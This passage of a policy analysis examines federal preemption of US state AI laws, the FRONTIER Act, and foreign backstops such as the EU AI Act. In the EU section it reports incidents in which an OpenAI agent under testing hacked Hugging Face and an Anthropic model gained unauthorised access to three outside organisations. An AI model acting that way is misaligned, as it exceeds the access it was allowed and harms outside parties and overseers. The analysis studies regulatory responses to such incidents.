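Federal ceilings can also block private lawsuits. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing any "requirement" on a medical device that differs from the federal ones. Charles Riegel was badly hurt when a catheter burst in his artery, and he sued its maker, Medtronic, under New York's ordinary negligence and product-liability law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this law also imposed "requirements", so Riegel couldn't use it to sue over a device the FDA had approved. Patients can't sue under the federal device statute either, so if the FDA is lenient about a design it has approved, others can do little about it.

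An attorney general's consumer-protection case and a parent's negligence case both rely on state law, so a single clause in a federal statute can block both. If only one federal department may enforce the rules that replace state law, no one else can step in when that department chooses not to enforce them.

### The case for one national rule

The best argument for federal control is expertise. Bullock thinks AI could become an extremely serious national security problem within ten years, and possibly within two. In his view, only the federal government could regulate it then, and it should start building the necessary skills now because it can't do so in a few months. He adds that Illinois at its best has a small fraction of the capacity for such projects that the federal government has at its worst.

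Security is another argument for preemption. The NSA's test of models' hacking ability is classified, and most state officials couldn't see the results. If twenty states each required their own audit, many more people would handle developers' security records and could leak them. There is also a democratic argument, since California can shape how developers train models used nationwide, even though residents of other states can't vote there.

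Companies and their allies put more weight on cost. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of one of the bills below, wants uniform standards instead of fifty sets of state rules, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Each new law brings its own definitions, deadlines and forms, and a small company has fewer sales to spread the legal fees over.

The arguments from expertise and security are convincing, but they support creating a federal regulator, which Congress could do with a floor. Only the arguments about cost, leaks and other states' voters support a ceiling, and at present they are fairly weak for frontier safety. The three state frontier laws are nearly alike and exempt smaller companies from their heavier duties. The cost argument is stronger for laws on hiring software, chatbots and privacy, which differ more and affect far more companies. It would also become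 stronger for frontier safety if many states passed conflicting audit laws.

### The failed moratoria and Executive Order 14365

Congress rejected broad preemption of state AI law in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Bullock observes that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December.

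On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed officials to use their existing powers against state AI laws. The order couldn't displace those laws itself, because preemption requires a statute or a rule that a statute authorises. The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money.

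The task force has few grounds to sue because no federal AI statute exists for state laws to contradict. It can argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's rules on the sale of pork, even though they mostly affect farmers in other states.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in August 2026 supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates fake nude images of real people. A statement of interest lets the government give the judge its view without becoming a party to the case. Minnesota's law concerns one harmful use of AI, so the case may reveal little about how the frontier laws would fare.

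The Justice Department has since created another task force, this one to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It appears to be separate from the task force that challenges state laws. The department is therefore organising both to bring AI cases and to limit what states can do.

### The FTC's proposed statement

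Order 14365 also told the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act could override state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. The agency published a proposal in July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies tell users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as they can.
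2. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, misleads those users.
3. The company has no defence if it did so to comply with state law.
4. Section 5 may therefore preempt a state law that requires such steering.

Ordinary mistakes don't count as steering, though a company could still get into trouble for lying about how often its system makes them.

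A developer might adjust a model that helps banks assess loan applicants because it fears liability in Colorado if the banks reject too many people from one racial group. The FTC might call this a hidden distortion. But if the developer told the banks about the adjustment, it would deceive nobody and obey both laws. Even under the proposal, truthful disclosure can prevent liability if users are likely to notice it. On that view, a state law makes it impossible to comply with Section 5 only if it also forbids the developer from disclosing the adjustment.

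As a fallback, the FTC could claim that such laws are an obstacle to Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency might argue that the laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument seems weak. States have long banned discrimination in lending, and it is hard to see how a federal ban on deceiving consumers would stop them.

Arnold & Porter expects companies to object as well, arguing that the proposal leaves terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity" undefined and that a government agency policing a model's ideology threatens free speech. The vague terms also make overreach easier. Nearly every chatbot is trained to refuse some requests or soften some answers. An FTC chair who disliked one developer could investigate that training as a hidden agenda and ignore the same training in a friendlier company's product.

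Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the AI law that was the proposal's main example. The FTC says the replacement law raises similar problems because developers may be liable for discrimination by their customers.

The statement was still a proposal when comments closed on 31 July. In a final version, the agency would tell companies how it reads Section 5, but a court would have to decide whether any state law is preempted. The statement poses little risk to the state frontier laws, because they require developers to publish and report information and don't dictate what a model should answer.

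### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but still let them regulate how people use one. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the three state frontier laws, according to Roll Call (2026).

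The boundary between development and use is hard to draw. No preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely, but federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

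By the same reasoning, a state law against offering children chatbots that encourage self-harm might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock isn't sure whether such laws would survive, but he is nearly certain that the draft would preempt a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

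In return, CAISI would become a regulator that writes rules on safety frameworks and licenses auditors. But if the commerce secretary wasn't interested, the rules could come late or require little, while the ban on state law would still apply. Bullock replies that even a neglected statute would be ready for officials to use once a scare changed their minds. June's order against Fable 5 supports his point, since officials who suddenly wanted to act had no suitable law. Still, he considers the draft worse than nothing, mainly because it would block any laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029.

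### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. It went to committee and had not advanced by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, had worried about the June draft but welcomed the narrower preemption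 in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the targets. Oddly, the bill would therefore impose uniformity where the states already largely agree and leave alone the chatbot and hiring laws, where they differ more. The word "new" could also be disputed, because California could argue that duties it imposed in 2025 aren't new.

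Some of the federal duties would be stronger than the state ones. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. A violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

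But the federal duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous biology model with a tenth of that computing power, the bill wouldn't require it to disclose its safety tests, and no state could require it either. The ban also has no expiry date and would take effect immediately, a year before large developers had to publish their federal safety frameworks.

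### What an unwilling Commerce Department could do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary for AI security would run most of the system. The commerce secretary would choose this official without a Senate vote. The bill provides no protection against removal, though such protection might not survive *Slaughter*. Its only dedicated funding is fees to cover a register of large developers. The table shows how much of the bill depends on Commerce acting.

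| Part of the bill | What Commerce must do first | If Commerce does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Nothing, though it should set minimum standards | Developers still publish, but can promise very little |
| Incident reports | Set up a confidential reporting system | Developers have nowhere to file most reports |
| Licensed auditors | License at least one | The duty to hire one never begins |
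| Suits by state attorneys general | Probably write rules for opting in | States may be unable to sue |
| Emergency restrictions on a model | Decide that the risk is imminent | No other federal official can impose them on that ground |

A court could probably order Commerce to write the minimum standards and the licensing rules, because the bill gives it 180 days for each. A group that applied for an auditor's licence and got no answer would also have a good reason to sue. But a court probably couldn't order Commerce to write the rules for state attorneys general, because the bill says the under secretary "may" write them, and under *Norton* courts can compel only steps that the law requires. The bill lets attorneys general enforce the federal duties if they opt in under those rules. States could argue that they don't need to wait for the rules, but a developer would certainly argue that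 they do.

The Justice Department could also block or pause state lawsuits by filing its own. If it sued a developer first, no state could sue over the same violations while the federal case was pending. If a state sued first, a federal suit would put the state's case on hold. The state could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. But if an administration reluctant to enforce the law agreed to a small penalty and a judge entered it as a final judgment, the state's case might be over, even if it was strong.

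Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but never lower them. To raise them, it would have to take public comments and explain why the exempted companies posed no catastrophic risk, so a court might reject an increase that was plainly a favour to those companies. The ban on lowering thresholds would also stop an under secretary who wanted to extend the duties to smaller models.

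### Licensed auditors and company-chosen auditors

Illinois's annual audit checks whether a developer has kept its own promises, so a company that promises little will pass if it does what it promised. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

The FRONTIER Act copies this annual audit almost exactly. For the largest developers, it adds "independent verification organizations" licensed by Commerce. These would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. They would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't withhold bad findings. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of any organization that lost its independence from the industry or approved models that proved inadequately protected.

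Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models improve. That is an advantage over Illinois's fixed requirements. But developers would choose and presumably pay their verifiers, so lenient verifiers could attract more clients. The main defence against such leniency would be Commerce's willingness to revoke licences.

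Bullock thinks only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage developers under Illinois's system from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. The FRONTIER Act would weaken that threat for licensed verifiers. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection exists because few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with few private plaintiffs able to sue, disciplining verifiers would depend on Commerce.

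A developer could also ignore its verifier's advice. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or reply to its reports, but none for leaving a risk unfixed. The Commerce Department could partly close this gap through its minimum standards. Otherwise, the verifier's strongest option would be to refer an imminent danger to the commerce secretary, who could decline to act.

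Illinois's weaker audit might therefore achieve more if the Commerce Department is unwilling to act, because the audit starts on a fixed date and needs no licence from anyone. The federal system would clearly be better if the department were both capable and willing.

Neither kind of auditor would find everything, and employees may know what a developer has withheld from both. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. An engineer could report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but the bill wouldn't protect her job if her employer found out.

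### Who may block a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary immediately suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the initial order would lapse within 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A longer restriction would need written findings, and a court could review it. These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June, although a developer could wait more than a month before a judge heard anything except a constitutional claim.

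The bill would also forbid other federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the letter about Fable 5, which cited other grounds, and an official could cite those grounds again to avoid the new procedure.

Anthropic's own proposal would restrain the government more. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

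Requiring officials to make their case in court before blocking a model protects well against another improvised order, but it takes time, and an AI agent could do great damage while lawyers prepare their evidence. The requirement wouldn't help against neglect, since an official who doesn't want to block a model can decline to bring a case.

### Compromises

Trump can veto any AI bill until January 2029. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a chance for light-touch rules, because a bill will have to satisfy both a Congress that wants regulation and a White House that wants little of it. Supporters of a federal regulator may well have to accept some preemption of state law to get one, so the terms of that preemption matter.

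The easiest improvement is to narrow the scope of preemption. Bullock would accept an exchange in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with robust federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but Congress would still have to limit the ban on state rules to the companies that the federal duties cover.

An expiry date on federal preemption limits how long a mistake can last. A three-year bar on state AI laws that began in early 2027 would end in early 2030, a year into the next presidential term. State laws would then take effect again unless the states had repealed them, though state offices might have lost the staff who understood the laws. But the expiry date would not help if a federal department ignored its duties during those three years.

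Conditional preemption would be better. State audit rules could stay in force until Commerce had licensed enough auditors, and state reporting rules until the federal reporting system was running. If the federal system later stopped working, the state rules would take effect again. An administration that wanted to be rid of state law would have to build the federal replacement first. Congress would need to define "working" by facts that a court can check, such as the number of active licences, because officials would otherwise be judging their own performance.

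Congress could also let states enforce the federal standards without Commerce's help. The 2010 law that created the CFPB lets state attorneys general enforce the bureau's rules, even against national banks. The bureau may join a state's case, but the statute doesn't automatically pause the case. An AI law on this model would let states sue from the first day and require developers to send them incident reports directly. Giving the Justice Department a short head start and capping the total penalty for one violation would prevent suits from piling up.

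State enforcement works only as well as the rules that states have to enforce. If the Commerce Department required developers to publish only a two-page framework, even determined state attorneys general enforcing that rule could only make sure that every developer published one. If the federal requirement were a floor, any state could require more.

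## International backstops

Congress can displace state AI law but not the laws of other countries. An international backstop is a body outside the United States that can respond when American enforcers don't. Its authority comes from foreign law or a treaty, so a new president can't dismiss its leaders or stop its funding, though he can threaten the governments behind it.

Among international backstops, only a foreign regulator can order a company to act. Treaty bodies review governments, and technical networks share tests and findings among experts.

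| Form | Whom it can act on | Strongest tool | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign regulator | Companies that sell in its market | A fine or a ban from that market | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Treaty body | Governments that joined the treaty | Public criticism | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Technical network | Nobody | Published tests | The network of national AI institutes |

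A developer may also follow European rules worldwide because one policy is simpler than two. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. It can protect Americans, but it isn't a backstop, because the developer can stop applying the rules outside Europe whenever it likes.

### The pause on foreign bribery cases

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies, and foreign ones with certain ties to the United States, to bribe foreign officials. It is the best historical test of an international backstop because 46 countries have promised to ban the same conduct under a 1997 convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

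On 10 February 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to open no new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days unless the attorney general approved an exception. He argued that enforcement was hurting American companies abroad. Enforcement appetite had fallen, but the statute hadn't changed, and Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) reminded clients that bribery was still illegal. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so the next administration could still pursue many bribes paid during the pause.

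Article 5 of the OECD convention forbids countries from letting national economic interest influence bribery investigations. Trump's stated reason seems to conflict with that rule. The OECD Working Group on Bribery, in which member countries review one another, could question American officials, send a delegation to Washington and publish a critical report. In an extreme case it could warn other countries to be more careful in dealing with American companies, but it couldn't reopen a case or fine anyone.

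In an earlier case, Britain dropped an investigation of the arms maker BAE Systems in 2006 after Saudi Arabia threatened to end cooperation on security. The Working Group criticised the decision and kept pressing Britain to replace its outdated bribery law. This pressure helped bring about a new law in 2010, but the group never got the investigation reopened. The US Justice Department brought its own case, and BAE pleaded guilty and paid $400 million.

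In March 2025, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed an anti-corruption task force. One group of senior officials shares strategy, and another proposes ways to cooperate on cases. The task force created no new powers, but its members could already prosecute some bribery committed abroad. British prosecutors, for instance, can charge a company with failing to prevent bribery elsewhere if it does part of its business in Britain. The members also had experience with large cases. When the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay €3.6 billion over bribery in 2020, about €2.1 billion went to France and nearly €1 billion to Britain.

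American enforcement resumed after four months, on narrower terms. Guidelines issued on 9 June 2025 gave priority to bribery that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or took business from American companies. In August the Justice Department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribes in India and gave up about $4.7 million. In November a Guatemalan telecoms company agreed to pay about $118 million. But the department had already dropped some older cases, and Nephew (2026) concludes in *A Year Later* that the pause, staffing cuts and reversals on sanctions weakened American enforcement.

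It's too early to know whether other countries filled the gap left by the American enforcement pause. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to anti-corruption norms even without the United States. But Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes the foreign bribery cases that Australia and Brazil resolved that month as long-running, so they are weak evidence of a response to the pause. An American guilty plea that month is also weak evidence of revived enforcement appetite, because the Justice Department had announced the charges against the defendant, a former sales manager, in 2013, and Panama arrested him only in May 2026.

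Foreign prosecutors clearly kept working through the pause, but there is little sign yet that they took on the cases American prosecutors would otherwise have brought.

### How foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX

Foreign aviation regulators acted much faster in 2019. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed, killing 189. China grounded the model on 11 March, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had found no basis for grounding the plane, then grounded it on 13 March, when it was almost the only regulator that had not yet done so. The FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, so the foreign decisions may not have caused its reversal.

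Each regulator could act at once because it controlled its own airspace. None of them could stop American domestic flights, which continued until the FAA acted.

The foreign regulators had also failed to catch the plane's dangerous flight-control software before the crashes, largely because they had relied on the FAA's approval. One weak review therefore left passengers unprotected in many countries. After the crashes, European regulators did more of their own checking and let the plane return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. AI regulators who rely on CAISI's tests, or on a developer's own, would be taking the same risk, and they probably wouldn't get a warning as clear as a crash before the harm spread.

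### What the EU AI Act requires

The closest thing AI has to those regulators is the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists providers' basic duties, which are to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

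Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must test these models, reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026). Meta must still obey the Act. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can expect more questions.

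Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may include source code;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

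Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3 percent cap to those breaches too.

An implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gives companies some protection against overreach by letting those facing a fine see the case file and respond to preliminary findings. Anthropic had no similar opportunity before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

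The Act does much less to prevent neglect. The European Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues fall short. As Christoph explains, it can also close a matter by making a company's promises legally binding, even if those promises are weak.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't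 answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

The most important requests concern OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's hack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If the officials are right, the EU got early notice of an incident that California's SB 53 didn't cover.

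*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies' voluntary disclosures didn't satisfy the AI Office, which sent both of them requests for information. In September a Commission spokesman had said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

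The absence of AI Act fines so far doesn't necessarily mean the European Commission has little appetite for enforcement. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At a similar pace, the first AI Act fine would come in the second half of 2028, near the end of Trump's term.

These requests also don't show what Europe would do if American enforcers were idle, because the EU was one of several enforcers asking about the same events. The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). California was also investigating OpenAI.

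### Trade pressure and Europe's own appetite

A US president who wants to protect AI companies at home can also threaten the governments that regulate them abroad, so enforcement in the EU could weaken for the same reason as in the United States. In December 2025, weeks after the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, the United States barred a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the country. After the EU fined Google in July 2026, the United States threatened tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The earlier arithmetic on overlapping enforcers depends on foreign regulators deciding independently of Washington, and that assumption now looks too optimistic.

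The Commission did impose those fines, so the threats haven't stopped enforcement altogether. They may have more effect by discouraging it from opening cases. The Commission also negotiates trade deals for the whole EU, and the commissioners who decide on fines know what a tariff on European cars would cost. Christoph sees an advantage in having the Commission fine AI developers directly, because this avoids the uneven enforcement of EU privacy law by national authorities. But it gives Washington a single body to pressure.

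The United States could obstruct an evaluation more directly. While the June export controls were in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence from Commerce to show Fable 5 to a European evaluator. EU law might therefore have required access that American law prohibited without a licence.

Europe's appetite for enforcement can also change without American influence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law. The package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the package also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse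 material, from 2 December 2026.

The omnibus changed the law, so it isn't direct evidence about the AI Office's willingness to use its powers. It did not change the August 2026 start for general-purpose models. But until the end of 2027, the Act will be of little help to Americans who hope it will make companies fix biased hiring software.

Capacity is a more immediate problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help, but they have other jobs. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission who their main contact for enforcement would be.

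Other European enforcers can partly make up for a hesitant Commission. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check. New EU product liability rules will also let people sue over defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Products withheld from Europe

A developer can avoid much of the AI Act by not offering a model in the EU. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU and Apple delayed some AI features there, and both companies blamed European regulation.

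Leaving the EU market would be expensive for a large developer. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, and a 25% profit margin would earn €1 billion a year there. The largest possible fine for one breach would be €600 million, so the company would be better off staying and paying that fine once a year than leaving. It might also choose to pay the fine rather than fix an expensive problem. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat because it puts up to €4 billion of annual revenue at risk.

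Delay would cost the developer much less. If it held its newest model back from Europe for three months, it would lose at most about €250 million in profit, and far less if Europeans kept paying for the old one. During those months, Americans would be using a model that the Commission had little power to examine. As with the 737 MAX, European regulators can keep a dangerous product out of Europe without making it any safer for Americans.

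### Models used only inside a company

Developers often use their best models in-house before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate that these models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers in-house models, because it applies when a company places a model "on the market" or puts an AI system "into service".

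Pistillo's argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU.
2. To be useful in-house, a model usually has to be part of a larger system with tools and permissions.
3. The Act's preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service.
4. A model used in this way can therefore fall under the Act even if no customer ever sees it.

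A model can fall outside the Act in several ways. The Act exempts testing before release and models developed and used solely for scientific research. The preamble also excludes some purely internal uses that don't affect people's rights. Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly and wouldn't apply it to a general model that also writes a company's legal memos. Step 1 also requires use "in the Union", so a model that only engineers in San Francisco can reach may be beyond the Act if nobody in Europe uses what it produces.

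The hack of Hugging Face raises the related question of whether the Act covers agents that are still being tested, as OpenAI's was. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

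Scannell seems closer to the text, which depends on how a company supplies a model, not on where the model does damage. The Commission may have a safer route, because once a model is on sale in the EU, its developer must manage systemic risks over the model's whole life, including development. The AI Office could ask how OpenAI contained a model that it later released, without claiming that an escaped agent was "on the market". This route wouldn't help with a model that OpenAI never sells.

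### The Council of Europe convention and the AI institutes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed under Biden, but signing alone doesn't oblige it to carry out the treaty's duties. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, they can apply the same duties or choose other suitable measures. The treaty doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use.

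Countries that join the AI convention report their actions to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. It can't fine a developer or order a government to sue one. The OECD's Working Group also lacks those powers, but it has decades of practice in visiting countries and asking about particular cases. Even if the United States joined the convention, an administration that ignored a developer's false safety claims would face, at most, criticism and recommendations from other members.

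The network of national AI institutes has no authority over governments or companies, and political swings can affect it too. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members include the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. They have tested models together and compared methods. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, a trend that CSIS links to a wider political shift.

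The network can offer technical capacity. If an administration closed CAISI, a state attorney general could still rely on test results published by the British institute, or hire an expert who uses its methods. But the British institute depends on developers' cooperation for early access, and it may not be free to publish what it finds.

### Which American failures a foreign body can offset

Foreign regulators can do the most about a neglected risk when it lies in a model that people use worldwide. If the FTC ignored a developer that had advertised safety tests nobody ran, the European Commission could demand the records, test the model itself and fine the company based on its worldwide revenue. Neither federal preemption of state law nor a president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners would affect the European Commission's authority. Americans would probably also benefit from a fix to the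 model itself, because maintaining two versions costs money, but they might not get a protection that the developer can switch on by country, such as an age check.

Foreign regulators can do little for Americans harmed by a product sold only in the United States, and they cannot get them compensation. They are also poorly placed to stop a danger inside an American laboratory before it gets out.

International backstops can't offset American overreach either. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, European customers lost access along with everyone else, and no European body could restore it.

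American states could make more use of European enforcement than they do now. The AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can share with a state attorney general, but a state can demand information from companies directly. California could require any large frontier developer to send it copies of the safety documents and incident reports that the developer gives the Commission. The state's attorney general would then have the evidence even if officials in both Washington and Brussels decided not to use it.
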